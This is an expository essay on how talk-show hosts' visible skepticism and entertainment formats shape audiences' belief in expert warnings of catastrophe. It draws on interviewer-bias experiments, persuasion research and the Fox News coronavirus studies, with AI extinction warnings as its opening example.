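# How Skeptical Hosts and Entertainment Formats Affect Belief in Expert Warnings of Catastrophe

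## What can an interview change in its audience, and how is that measured?

On 5 October 2026 the comedian Jon Stewart interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, on the American satirical news program *The Daily Show*. Coxon had quit and publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Austin (2026) reported in *'More Sobering Than I Imagined'* that Stewart was "dumbstruck" by the end and called the conversation "more sobering than I imagined it to be".

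A catastrophe warning is a public statement by a relevant expert that a disaster affecting very many people is likely enough to warrant action. Experts have issued such warnings about nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and many people first hear them on a podcast, a comedy show or a televised debate. Researchers in psychology and political communication have studied how these settings affect audiences, but their findings are hard to compare unless one distinguishes what the host did, what kind of show it was, and which change in the audience they measured.

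### Why the audience judges the warner

Viewers of Stewart's program cannot check what happens inside an AI company. According to the review *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, laypeople in that position can replace the question "What is true?" with an easier one, "Whom do I believe?"

In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) had 237 people read a blog entry by an invented scientist and rate the writer on pairs of opposites such as competent–incompetent, honest–dishonest and ethical–unethical. The ratings fell into three components of trust: expertise, integrity and benevolence. With integrity held constant, expertise and benevolence were only weakly correlated (0.16, where 1 would mean perfect agreement). So a listener can accept that a guest knows the field and still suspect a motive. A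 host who asks about the guest's book sales is challenging the guest's integrity and benevolence, not their expertise.

Those readers had only a page of text and a blurred photograph. A viewer of an interview also sees the guest's face, hears the guest's voice, and sees how the host reacts after hearing the whole argument. The host's reaction is plausibly a strong cue, especially for viewers who know nothing else about the guest. Deciding whether to believe the guest is even harder for those viewers when another expert disagrees.

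### Kinds of doubt, and its absence

Host skepticism is doubt that a host shows toward a guest's claim, and its forms give the audience different things. A host who asks a probing question requests something missing, such as a mechanism or a number, without judging the claim. A host can also report a counterargument, which gives the audience an objection to weigh for itself. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, did this in March 2026 when moderating a talk by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that Kestin had collected objections from colleagues beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better able to interpret human goals.

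A host who shows disbelief through a raised eyebrow, a laugh or a flat tone rejects a claim without giving a reason. Ridicule goes further and makes the claim or the guest the joke. A host can make the same point in several of these ways. *The Correspondent, the Comic, and the Combatant* (Vraga, Edgerly and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on climate policy in which one actor played a talk-show host in three styles. The restrained host paraphrased a guest as thinking that corporations could be part of the solution. The aggressive host answered, "So, you want these corporations you call incompetent to help solve the problem." The comic host made the same point and added, "like that could fail."

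Tone matters because words alone often leave a host's doubt ambiguous. Stewart ended by asking how many people in the industry had spoken out: "Ten of you? Fifteen?" A viewer could hear this as dismay that so few had dared to speak, or as a hint that most insiders disagree with Coxon.

Hard questioning does not always hurt the guest, either. Clayman and Heritage compare two cases in *The News Interview*. In 1997 the BBC's Jeremy Paxman put essentially the same question to the British politician Michael Howard fourteen times, and Howard's standing fell. In 1988 the CBS anchor Dan Rather pressed George Bush over the Iran-Contra scandal; most viewers polled thought Rather was rude, and Bush's campaign gained. Both guests were politicians defending their own conduct, so a scientist giving a warning may fare differently.

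A host who accepts everything is not a neutral baseline either, because agreement is also a cue. *How Talk Show Interviews Affect Evaluations of Political Candidates*, by Boukes and Boomgaarden, cites content analyses which found that talk shows interview politicians in an overwhelmingly positive style. In the paper's own two experiments, such interviews improved viewers' opinion of the politician. A warm host can likewise make a weak warning seem more credible than it is.

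### Formats

Clayman and Heritage define the typical news interview as one in which a professional journalist questions someone connected to recent events. The exchange is formal, proceeds through questions and answers, and gives the audience no active part. Some programs fit this definition only partly. Larry King's program on CNN had newsworthy guests but took calls from viewers, and King came from talk radio.

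A long-form interview lasts roughly an hour or more and is usually a podcast or an online video. The host may be a comedian or an enthusiast with no training in journalism, and the guest has time to lay out a whole argument, which the host may not examine. Such shows can become more serious over time. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an analysis of fifteen years of one comedy podcast, in which crude jokes declined while discussion of elections, foreign policy and free speech increased, markedly from about 2016. Ash, Galletta and colleagues note that economists and political scientists have studied online talk shows far less than older media. Much of what follows about three-hour podcasts therefore relies on experiments with short clips.

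Comedy and late-night interviews present the warning as part of an entertainment show. The broadcast of Stewart's sober conversation with Coxon also included about ten minutes of jokes about AI executives and an argument with a cuddly animated mascot, which The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* (2026) recounts. Viewers may remember either part. In a staged debate, a second guest raises the doubts and the host moderates. This format gives both sides similar time, whatever the balance of expert opinion.

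### Five outcomes that can move apart

Perceived probability is how likely a person says the catastrophe is, and the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Kestin and Soares asked their audience for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose among seven ranges, so moving up one range could mean a rise of 5 percentage points or 20. The survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a less specific question, which asked people to rate AI on a seven-point scale from always an opportunity to always a risk. Someone worried only about jobs could choose the highest risk rating, so the scale doesn't measure the perceived probability of catastrophe.

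Concern is how worried people say they are, and it depends on whom they are worried for. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, 55 percent of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but they split almost evenly on concern for themselves.

Salience is whether the risk comes to mind unprompted, or ranks high among the problems a person names. In a poll published by the magazine The Argument, about a quarter of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. This gap matters because elites and institutions settle policy on low-salience issues more than popular demand does, according to research cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). People agree that a risk is important more readily than they rank it among their top concerns. Before Soares's talk, 93 percent of the Harvard respondents already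 agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, so the talk had little room to increase agreement on that item.

Policy support is agreement with a measure, such as regulation. Action is what people do, and pledges are a poor measure of it. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed people at a British cinema before and after *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about abrupt climate change. Nearly 44 percent said afterwards that they would try to do more than they already did. The researchers suspected that some of this was politeness, and questioned a few of the filmgoers again a month later. *Before and after the day after* studied the response to *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, by looking at messages to the White House, Congress, the ABC network and antinuclear groups.

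Research on nuclear war also provides the clearest evidence that these outcomes do not always change together. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. In one, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Americans generally expected to die in such a war, and 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Fiske thought this was partly because few people believed that their own actions would make a difference. *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war more for a few weeks but did not change their policy views or their estimates of its likelihood.

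The invented figures below illustrate this for a single warning. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three groups. One sees nothing, one sees an expert give the warning in a plain interview, and one sees the same expert make the same case on a comedy show.

| Outcome | Saw nothing | Plain interview | Comedy show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability (average) | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Concern (average, 1 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
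| Salience (name the risk unprompted) | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Policy support | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| Action (contact a representative) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The comedy show leaves people more worried than either of the other groups and nearly triples the share who think of the risk unprompted, but it also makes them think the catastrophe is less likely than if they had not seen it. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the show succeeded, depending on whether they asked only about worry or only about likelihood.

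### What counts as raising concern, and what as cheapening it

A broadcast raises concern if its viewers end up more worried than similar people who did not see it, and the increase matters more if it lasts longer than a week. A broadcast trivializes a warning if viewers remember it but believe it less, give it less weight or act on it less than they would if they had seen the same warning in a plain format. The hypothetical comedy show does both. Its viewers are more worried than the people in the first column, who did not see it, but their probability estimates, policy support and action are all lower than those in the second column, for the plain format.

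A fair test of whether an interview's format makes viewers take a warning less seriously has to check what they remember, so that forgetting isn't mistaken for an effect of the format. Researchers must also hold the arguments fixed, because viewers who lower their estimate of the risk after a host raises a good objection may have become better informed. Vraga and colleagues did this by changing the host's style while keeping every fact the same.

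There is also the matter of reach. Say the comedy show has 2 million viewers and the plain interview 200,000. On the figures above, the comedy show prompts 10,000 extra people to contact a representative and the plain interview 4,000, although each plain-interview viewer was four times as likely to be moved to act. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the comedy audience would ever have watched the plain version. (Probably most would not.)

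### How researchers find out

A randomized experiment assigns viewers to different versions by chance, so the groups should differ only in what they watched. Vraga and colleagues assigned 477 students to videos of about four minutes. The main weakness is that the viewing was artificial. The students earned course credit, saw an unknown host once and, as the researchers concede, probably paid more attention than an ordinary viewer would. Their experience differs from that of a listener who has followed a podcaster for years. Randomizing real viewing is possible but laborious. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did this in their study of Fox News and CNN viewing, the subject of EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, and measured factual beliefs, attitudes and the importance of issues separately.

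In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask an audience the same questions twice. They can study a real event this way, but they usually have no comparison group, so the effects of anything else that changed in between can be mistaken for effects of the show. Fiske reports that after *The Day After* aired, people who had skipped the film were also thinking more about nuclear war, apparently because of the publicity around it. People also choose whether to be in an audience, and those who have just heard a speaker argue that something is dangerous may feel some pressure to rate the danger higher. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the survey.

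A natural experiment uses an accident of timing or place to separate cause from correlation. If a storm knocked out the broadcast in some counties and not in others, researchers could later compare the two groups. This method can measure effects on real viewers at home, over weeks if necessary. But it assumes that the accident affected the outcome only through the broadcast, which nobody can fully prove. For instance, the storm might also have kept people indoors, where they watched or did other things that influenced their beliefs.

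In any study design, a statistically reliable result can still be tiny. Effect size compares a change with the ordinary spread of people's answers. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Among the filmgoers Lowe and colleagues studied, average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 before the film to 4.39 after it on a five-point scale. The standard deviation was about 0.84, so the effect size is 0.19 divided by 0.84, or about 0.23. A shift of that size would move a viewer from the middle of the original audience to above about 59 percent of it. Most viewers (61 percent) did not change their answer, while 26 percent moved up and 12 percent moved down. Viewers' average rating of how likely they were to experience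 climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale, an effect of about −0.13.

Scholars expect shifts of roughly this size from one broadcast. In the Niskanen Center's *How presidential debates influence voters*, the political scientist Ethan Porter describes the prevailing view that media effects are likely small, if they exist at all, even for debates that 70 million people watch.

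## Does a host's visible doubt change what viewers think of the guest?

A television interviewer's manner alone can moderately change viewers' opinion of a guest, at least when viewers have little other information. Elisha Babad, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has studied this effect since the 1990s. Spoken objections work differently, and most evidence about their effects comes from studies of persuasive messages and news articles.

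### One guest, two hosts

In *Preferential Treatment in Television Interviewing*, Babad (1999) showed American students clips of Israeli interviewers from real broadcasts, averaging seven seconds each, with the guest out of shot. The students knew no Hebrew, so they judged the interviewers' manner alone. One prominent interviewer had questioned both candidates for prime minister before the 1996 election, for about 90 minutes each, and was plainly warmer to one than to the other. Tikochinski and Babad (2022) report an effect size of 2.60 for this difference in *Perceived Epistemic Authority (Source Credibility) of a TV Interviewer Moderates the Media Bias Effect*. Behaviors that shaped such impressions included smiling, leaning forward, sarcasm and attempts to control the guest.

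Babad's *The psychological price of media bias* (2005) used that footage in an experiment. A geology professor in his sixties posed as the guest and talked about nonpolitical matters in the same studio. Babad then made two videos of about four minutes each. One alternated clips of the professor with friendly clips of the interviewer, and the other alternated the same clips of the professor with hostile clips of the interviewer. In both, the professor was on screen for 147 seconds and the interviewer for 83.

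Each viewer saw one version and then rated the guest, usually believing he was a politician running for election. Foreign viewers heard Hebrew they could not understand, and Israeli viewers watched without sound. So if the guest's ratings differed between the two versions, the interviewer's manner must have caused the difference.

Viewers of the hostile version thought less of the guest. Most of the difference came from the host's hostility, since friendliness helped the guest little. Babad found a similar effect after describing the guest as a professor, the closest these experiments came to an expert witness.

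*Media bias in interviewers' nonverbal behavior* (Babad and Peer, 2010) combined seven replications from several countries and found the effect consistent. *Media Literacy and Media Bias* (Babad, Peer and Hobbs, 2012) describes the effect in those replications as moderate. The table shows the 2012 paper's own results and those of the 2022 study. The ratings are averages over traits such as "convincing", "intelligent" and "genuine".

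| Viewers | Scale | Friendly host | Hostile host | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 US high school students (2012) | 1–9 | 4.76 | 3.91 | 0.73 |
| 52 US high school students in a media literacy course (2012) | 1–9 | 4.11 | 4.30 | −0.18 |
| 105 students in Israel (2022) | 1–7 | 3.91 | 3.55 | 0.41 |
| Those who saw the interviewer as an authority (2022) | 1–7 | 4.13 | 3.41 | 0.77 |
| Those who did not (2022) | 1–7 | 3.73 | 3.74 | about 0 |

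Samples this small leave much room for chance. A rough calculation puts the plausible effect at about 0.05 to 1.4 for the 36 American students and about 0 to 0.8 for the 105 students in Israel. Earlier replications make a true effect of zero unlikely, but they all used the same footage of one interviewer and one main guest. Repeating the experiment in another country tests whether other viewers react the same way, but not whether the effect would be the same with a different host or guest.

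In the 2022 study, viewers were also more willing to vote for the guest with the friendly interviewer than with the hostile one (3.10 against 2.44 on the seven-point scale), and they liked the guest more (3.50 against 2.76). The liking result needs repeating, because liking had not depended on the interviewer in the earlier replications. Viewers' estimates of how likely the guest was to be elected differed less, and that difference could be due to chance.

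None of these viewers could understand what was said, so the experiment isolates the effect of the interviewer's manner. The main limitation is that it doesn't show how much that manner matters when viewers can follow the guest's argument. It also measures only opinions of the guest, and a viewer can think less of a scientist without changing their estimate of the danger.

### Which viewers take the cue

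Tikochinski and Babad also had their viewers rate the interviewer on traits such as forcefulness, trustworthiness and competence, and split the viewers at the median rating. Hostility lowered the guest's rating by 0.72 points among viewers who saw the interviewer as more of an authority, but did not lower it among the rest.

This suggests that a respected podcaster's skepticism would do more harm than a stranger's, but the evidence is thin. Viewers formed their opinion of the interviewer while watching, so those who saw him as an authority may also have differed from the others in another way, such as by paying more attention to him. A stronger test would tell viewers, at random, that the interviewer was either a celebrated journalist or a trainee.

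Babad and Peer also found that they could eliminate the effect simply by telling viewers to try to be objective and ignore the interviewer's behavior. These viewers even thought slightly better of the guest when the interviewer was hostile. Babad and Tikochinski, in a plain-language summary of the research, attribute this to slower, more careful thinking. That may be right, but the instruction also reveals what the experiment is about, and some viewers may have overcorrected.

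As the table shows, the interviewer did not sway students in a media literacy course either. Babad and colleagues did not assign students to the course at random, so those who chose it may already have been harder to influence. School officials expected nearly all students to take the course eventually, which makes this explanation less likely, but the researchers had no data confirming that the comparison group ever took it.

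Guests also have some influence on the outcome. Babad and Peer replaced one short segment, in which the professor looked stern, with one in which he beamed while talking about his granddaughters. This also reversed the effect. Someone warning of a catastrophe would find this hard to do, because smiling while predicting millions of deaths will seem odd.

The interviewer's hostility also hurt the guest more when viewers regarded him as politically "one of them", and did no harm when they regarded him as "one of us". If this carries over to experts, a sneer at a climate scientist would do the most damage among viewers who already see climate scientists as political opponents.

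### When doubt rebounds

Viewers can also turn against the person who shows the doubt. Seiter, Weger and colleagues showed 151 students a debate between two women about children's television (*Impression Management in Televised Debates*, 2009). While one spoke, a small inset showed her opponent, who either kept a neutral face or shook her head, rolled her eyes, smirked and silently mouthed words such as "What?" On a seven-point scale, the opponent's likeability fell from 4.84 with a neutral face to 4.17 with moderate disagreement and 3.71 with nearly constant disagreement. The speaker's likeability hardly changed (3.67, 3.67 and 3.84).

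The doubter's role may explain the contrast with Babad's results. Seiter and colleagues suggest that viewers do not trust an opponent's reaction, since an opponent has an obvious reason to look unimpressed. A host is supposed to be neutral, so viewers may take a host's grimace as information about the guest. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The students in the debate study could hear the arguments, and they rated liking, which had not depended on the interviewer in Babad's earlier studies either.

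In earlier experiments by the same group, an opponent's silent disagreement sometimes raised the speaker's credibility, but lowered it when the audience already suspected the speaker was untruthful. A host's sneer may therefore do the most harm to a guest whose motives viewers already question, such as a scientist with a book to sell or a researcher attacking a former employer.

The newest experiments on interviewers, by David Clementson and Wenqing Zhao of the University of Georgia, concern open accusations. *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* (2025), from the university's Grady College, summarizes three of them. When an interviewer from one partisan side accused a politician from the other of deception, the accusation increased trust among the politician's own supporters. When a liberal Democrat appeared on Fox News, viewers of both parties who found the interviewer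 more hostile also trusted the politician more. That last result is a correlation, and people who already liked the politician may have been quicker to see hostility.

The accusation itself may matter less than who is interviewing whom. In two of the three experiments in *Reaching across the aisle or feeding the base?* (Clementson and Fiore, 2023), voters trusted their own side's politician on the opposing side's channel more than an opposing politician on their own side's channel, whether or not the interviewer made an accusation. A scientist with no party lacks this protection from loyal supporters, except perhaps when the scientist's warning has become a partisan cause.

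Mutz and Reeves (2005), in *The New Videomalaise*, found that uncivil political arguments on television held viewers' interest, which gives producers another reason to air them, but lowered viewers' trust in politics. Their experiments used arguments between politicians, not between a host and a guest.

### How news interviewers press a guest while looking neutral

Professional interviewers have ways to challenge a guest without showing doubt of their own. The sociologist Steven Clayman has cataloged many of them by transcribing broadcasts in detail. Clayman (2007) explains in *Questions in Broadcast Journalism* that journalists in news interviews are expected to do little besides ask questions. They even leave out the "uh huh" and "right" of ordinary conversation, because these could sound like agreement. They also avoid signs of disapproval, as Clayman (2002) notes in *Dilemmas of Neutralism*.

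An interviewer can still challenge a guest in the statement that introduces a question. In 1989 a BBC interviewer reminded Margaret Thatcher that she had promised to join the European exchange rate mechanism when the time was right, added that people were saying "that means never", and asked her to define the conditions. This introduction made her usual answer look evasive before she could repeat it.

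Interviewers also commonly attribute a challenge to somebody else. In 1985, a guest on the ABC program *Nightline* argued that the record on storing low-level nuclear waste gave no cause for optimism. The interviewer replied that a Doctor Yalow, who had appeared earlier in the program, seemed to think the problem was eminently soluble. The guest answered Yalow's point about reprocessing fuel rods. The audience heard two people who knew the subject disagree, without learning which of them the interviewer believed.

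A question's wording can make it more or less accusatory. Suppose a virologist warns that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. "Why do you expect that?" is a request for reasons. "Isn't that alarmist?" favors a yes so strongly that, according to Clayman, guests regularly treat questions of this form as opinions to dispute. "How can you frighten people like this?" is an accusation because it implies that no acceptable explanation exists.

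Clayman and Fox (2017) point out in *Hardballs* that journalists in the United States and Britain maintain a neutral stance quite consistently but vary more in how aggressive they are. In *From adversarialism to antagonism*, Montgomery (2024) describes a shift from questioning toward argument in broadcast interviews that hold public figures to account, with guests increasingly challenging the interview itself.

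Podcast hosts mostly work outside these rules, and many freely say "wow" or "that's insane." A listener to a three-hour conversation may hear hundreds of small signals of belief or doubt that a news anchor would have suppressed. Clayman's research describes how interviewers talk but does not measure what audiences conclude. No experiment has compared an objection attributed to someone else, like the one on *Nightline*, with the same objection made in the host's own name.

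### Objections answered and objections left hanging

Research on persuasion comes closer to measuring the effect of the objection itself. Suppose a seismologist writes that a city should reinforce its buildings against a coming earthquake. A one-sided message gives only the reasons to reinforce them. A two-sided message also mentions an objection, for instance that earlier forecasts failed. It is called refutational if the writer answers the objection and nonrefutational if not.

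In the 1991 paper *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, Mike Allen compared three kinds of message. Messages that raised an objection and answered it persuaded people most, messages that mentioned no objection came next, and messages that raised an objection without answering it persuaded people least.

Daniel O'Keefe returned to the question in 1999 with a larger review of 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. On topics other than advertising, answering an objection made a message more credible and more persuasive than ignoring it. Mentioning an objection without answering it made the message less persuasive but had no significant effect on its credibility. The audience's education and initial opinion made little difference to these results. In advertising, an unanswered objection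 raised credibility and did not change persuasiveness, perhaps because people expect sellers to admit nothing.

Such choices usually have only a small effect on persuasion, and sometimes none. Still, they can harm a guest's case and credibility separately. An unanswered objection seems to weaken the case without discrediting the person making it. Babad's hostile interviewer, however, discredited the guest even though no argument was in dispute.

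A host can create either situation with the same objection. If the host says that most virologists consider the risk remote and then goes to a commercial break, the audience hears no reply, but if the host waits, the audience may hear a good one. Guests therefore have a reason to welcome hard questions, such as the ones Kestin put to Soares at Harvard, as long as they have time to answer. Long interviews give them more of that time than a four-minute television slot.

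In two-sided messages, however, the speaker normally raises the objection, and audiences may take this as a sign of honesty. In an interview the host raises it, so the guest gets less credit for candor. But the audience also has less reason to suspect that the guest picked an objection that was easy to answer. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. Writers can also revise an answer until it works, whereas a guest has a few seconds.

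*Expert interviews, good questioning and the epistemic duties of journalism*, an article by a philosopher, argues that hosts can ask useful questions without scientific training. It recommends asking experts to expand on their claims and contesting those claims, so that the experts have to justify what they say and make their evidence accessible. The article is a proposal about what journalists owe their audiences, and it does not test whether such questions give listeners more accurate beliefs.

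### When the reporter settles the point

A host who has heard an objection and an answer can also tell the audience which is right. When journalists do this in a factual dispute, researchers call it adjudication. *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (Pingree, Brossard and McLeod, 2014) compared adjudication with "he said/she said" reporting, in which the journalist reports both claims without saying which is right. Adjudication corrected readers' factual beliefs. Readers also thought better of the news, felt better informed and were more likely to want such news again.

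One drawback was that adjudication made readers with less interest in the issues less confident in their own ability to find the truth in politics. The American Press Institute, summarizing the research, reports that uninterested readers also found politics more complicated afterward. It recommends further tests of disputes in which the facts clearly favor one side. Many arguments about expert warnings include such disputes.

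These experiments used written news, where a reporter has time to check claims. A podcast host usually has to respond at once, often to a forecast that no available fact can settle, like a pandemic beginning within ten years. The host can check only the factual claims used to support the forecast, such as what share of virologists in a survey shared the guest's concern, or whether a laboratory accident happened as described. Checking these claims could still change the audience's beliefs, because a guest who misstates the survey gives listeners a good reason to doubt the forecast too.

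### From politicians to scientists with warnings

There is more direct evidence that a host's sneer hurts the person giving a warning than that a hard question helps them if they answer it well, since Babad varied only the interviewer's hostility. But the experiments did not include any claim for viewers to believe, so it is an inference that a worse opinion of the guest leads to less belief in the warning. That inference is reasonable when viewers cannot judge the claim and instead decide whom to believe.

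Researchers have good evidence that raising and answering objections helps persuade people, but it comes mainly from messages with a single speaker. The claim that answering a host's hard question helps a guest in the same way is an extrapolation, and so is the claim that a good answer impresses viewers more when the host's tone is tougher.

Viewers may not recognize a good answer. Clementson and Zhao (2023), in *When a journalist and politician engage in deception detection*, showed voters interviews in which a journalist accused a politician of dodging a question. Voters seemed unable to tell whether the accusation was accurate and relied on the politician's demeanor. In a second experiment, the politician honestly refuted a dishonest journalist, but voters still paid more attention to demeanor than to words. A spoken refutation helped only in a third experiment, where partisanship was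 a factor, and only among Democrats judging a politician of their own party.

If viewers treat scientists the same way, a nervous expert with an excellent reply could do worse than a fluent one with a poor reply. A technical subject might strengthen this effect, because viewers are even less able to judge the content. But people may listen more charitably to a scientist than to a politician, whom they expect to be evasive.

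Research on manner in media interviews is sparse, and most of it uses small samples of interviews with politicians and other prominent people, as *Prediction of Communication Effectiveness During Media Skills Training Using Commercial Automatic Non-verbal Recognition Systems* (2021) observes. No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to vary how hard a podcast host pushes back against a scientist. Such a study would be simple to run. Researchers could record a guest giving a warning and answering questions, film a host asking those questions once with a straight face and once with a smirk, and cut the answers from some versions. They would then ask viewers about both the danger and the guest.

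The other large gap is length, since Babad's viewers saw the interviewer for 83 seconds and gave their first impressions immediately. In a three-hour interview, the effect of an early smirk might fade as the guest's arguments accumulate, or it might shape how listeners hear the rest. Regular listeners also know how a host normally behaves, so they can tell a habitual joker's grin from real disbelief and may notice when a host who laughs at everything stops laughing.

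## What did talk-show hosts do to belief in the coronavirus warnings?

In early 2020, Sean Hannity played down the threat of the coronavirus on Fox News, the most-watched American cable network, while Tucker Carlson stressed it on the same network. Hannity's viewers took precautions about a week later than Carlson's. Economists also estimate that more people caught the virus and died where Hannity was relatively popular. The difference in timing is a correlation, and the size of the effect on deaths is very uncertain, but this is the best evidence of how a host's attitude affects a regular audience outside the laboratory. It concerns what the hosts themselves said about the threat, not how they treated guests.

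### Two hosts on one network

Carlson's program aired at 8 p.m. Eastern time and Hannity's at 9, and each drew about 4 million viewers a day. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues compared the two in *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020) because their audiences and politics were so similar. For the revised version, *Opinions as Facts* (2022), the researchers analyzed the 2019 transcripts with language software and found that Hannity's program resembled Carlson's more than almost any other prime-time program on Fox News or its rival MSNBC.

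On 28 January, more than a month before the first reported American death, Carlson spent much of his program on the virus, and he kept covering it through February. He blamed China for hiding the danger. Hannity mentioned the virus in late January but not again until the end of February, when he began accusing Democrats of using it as a political weapon. *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2020) quotes his 10 March broadcast, in which he put American deaths at around 30 and compared them with the 26 people shot in Chicago over one weekend. President Trump declared a national emergency three days later, and Hannity began calling the virus a crisis.

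To measure this difference, Bursztyn and colleagues paid people to read the full script of every episode that mentioned the virus. Five readers judged whether each episode indicated that the virus was likely to cause many deaths or serious illnesses in the United States. For almost the whole period, they rated Carlson's show as treating the threat more seriously than the other Fox programs did, and Hannity's as treating it less seriously. The two shows' ratings had converged by mid-March.

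Carlson did more than pass on what experts said. For much of February, even Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, suggested that the country would probably contain the virus. The comparison is therefore between an alarmed host and a dismissive one at a time when many experts had not yet clearly warned the public.

Viewers might have discounted both men as entertainers. Fox News itself had argued in court that viewers can tell from the "general tenor" of a leading anchor's program that he is not stating facts. In December 2020 Bursztyn and colleagues tested this possibility on about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News and MSNBC. Before guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of coronavirus cases on a past date, each viewer could choose one television clip to help. About 75 percent of the Fox viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers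 chose an opinion program over a straight news program. Raising the prize for a correct guess from $10 to $100 made no difference. Most said an opinion program was at least as likely as the news to contain the answer, though some may have thought every clip useless and picked the most enjoyable.

### When viewers changed their behavior

On 3 April 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked them whether they had significantly changed any behavior because of the virus, and on what date. The most common early changes were washing hands more and avoiding other people or large events.

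On average, people changed their behavior around 11 March. After adjustment for age, income, education and other viewing, Hannity's viewers did so 4.5 days later than viewers of other Fox programs, and Carlson's viewers 3.4 days earlier, each with a margin of error of about two and a half days. Only 16 percent of the sample had changed anything before 1 March. Watching Carlson raised the chance of changing by then by 12 percentage points, and watching Hannity lowered it by 11. Both gaps then narrowed, and by 1 April 92 percent of the sample had changed something.

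These figures have weaknesses because people were recalling dates from weeks earlier, and those who didn't want to hear about a virus may have preferred Hannity for that reason. The survey asked what people did, not how likely they thought harm was, so we can't tell whether Hannity's viewers thought the danger was small or just hadn't thought about it much.

### Sunset as an accident of timing

The researchers next compared recorded cases and deaths across about 3,100 counties. Counties where Hannity's audience was large relative to Carlson's had more cases and more deaths. But these counties might differ in other ways that explain the result. For example, people there might eat out early in the evening, which would make them miss Carlson's show and expose them to the virus in restaurants.

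To get around this, Bursztyn and colleagues used differences in sunset time as a natural experiment, or what economists call an instrument. Americans switch on their televisions as it gets dark, and viewing peaks about two and a half hours after sunset. On 1 February 2020 the sun set at 5:19 p.m. in Philadelphia and at 6:05 p.m. in Louisville, Kentucky, so viewing should peak at about 7:50 in Philadelphia and 8:35 in Louisville. A larger share of people in Louisville would therefore still be watching television when Hannity came on at 9.

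Sunset time alone is a poor instrument because lighter evenings might also keep people out in bars. The researchers therefore combined it with Fox News's general popularity. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of households watching Hannity in four imaginary cities.

| | Fox News has 20% of viewers | Fox News has 5% of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Late sunset: 50% of households watching television at 9 p.m. | 10% | 2.5% |
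| Early sunset: 45% of households watching television at 9 p.m. | 9% | 2.25% |
| Extra Hannity viewers from a late sunset | 1 point | 0.25 points |

A late sunset gives Hannity four times as many extra viewers in cities where Fox News is popular as in other cities. If his program helped the virus spread, a late sunset should also be associated with a larger increase in cases where Fox News is popular. Lighter evenings that raised infections everywhere would not by themselves produce this difference, nor would worse hospitals in those cities.

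The full calculation also accounts for Carlson's audience and adjusts for income, age, health, population density, past voting and many other factors. The 2022 version bases its main instrument on how many households had a non-Fox channel on during Hannity's hour, and uses the sunset method as a check. The two methods give nearly the same results.

The next table gives the 2022 results for a county whose audience leaned toward Hannity one standard deviation more than another county's, roughly a typical difference between television markets. The ranges come from the published standard errors. The percentages are approximate because the researchers worked with logarithms.

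| Cumulative total | Direct comparison | With the instrument | Rough 95% range with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases by 14 March | 5% more | 36% more | 17% to 55% more |
| Cases by 11 April | 8% more | 10% more | 25% fewer to 45% more |
| Deaths by 28 March | 4% more | 26% more | 10% to 42% more |
| Deaths by 4 April | 6% more | 38% more | 8% to 67% more |
| Deaths by 11 April | 9% more | 33% more | 1% fewer to 66% more |

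The 2020 version estimated the effect at about 32 percent more cases on 14 March and 23 percent more deaths on 28 March. Much of the harm presumably fell on people who watched neither program, since a viewer who takes no precautions can infect anyone.

### How far to trust the estimates

Fox News rejected the research when the first version appeared. A spokeswoman said it relied on "selective cherry-picked clips" of Hannity's coverage, Michigan Public (2020) reported. That objection doesn't apply to the seriousness ratings, because the readers who made them read whole scripts.

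The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a harder problem, that places where people watch more of one program may differ from other places in ways nobody measured. He made this argument in the discussion below his post *Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Gelman, 2020), which parodied the study by pretending that economists had measured the deadliness of following various professors on Twitter, with book sales as the instrument. He thought a clever instrument can distract researchers from looking for those differences. He also pointed out that many large influences on the early spread of the virus had nothing to do with Fox News.

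The researchers defend their findings mainly with a long series of checks. The instrument was not significantly related to income, age, Republican voting or belief in human-caused climate change, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out sizable links with income and race. The results held up under hundreds of combinations of adjustments. A reader of Gelman's blog had asked for proof that a few extreme places weren't responsible for the results. When the 2022 version leaves out five states with major outbreaks, including New York and Washington, the effects shrink slightly and become less certain but don't disappear.

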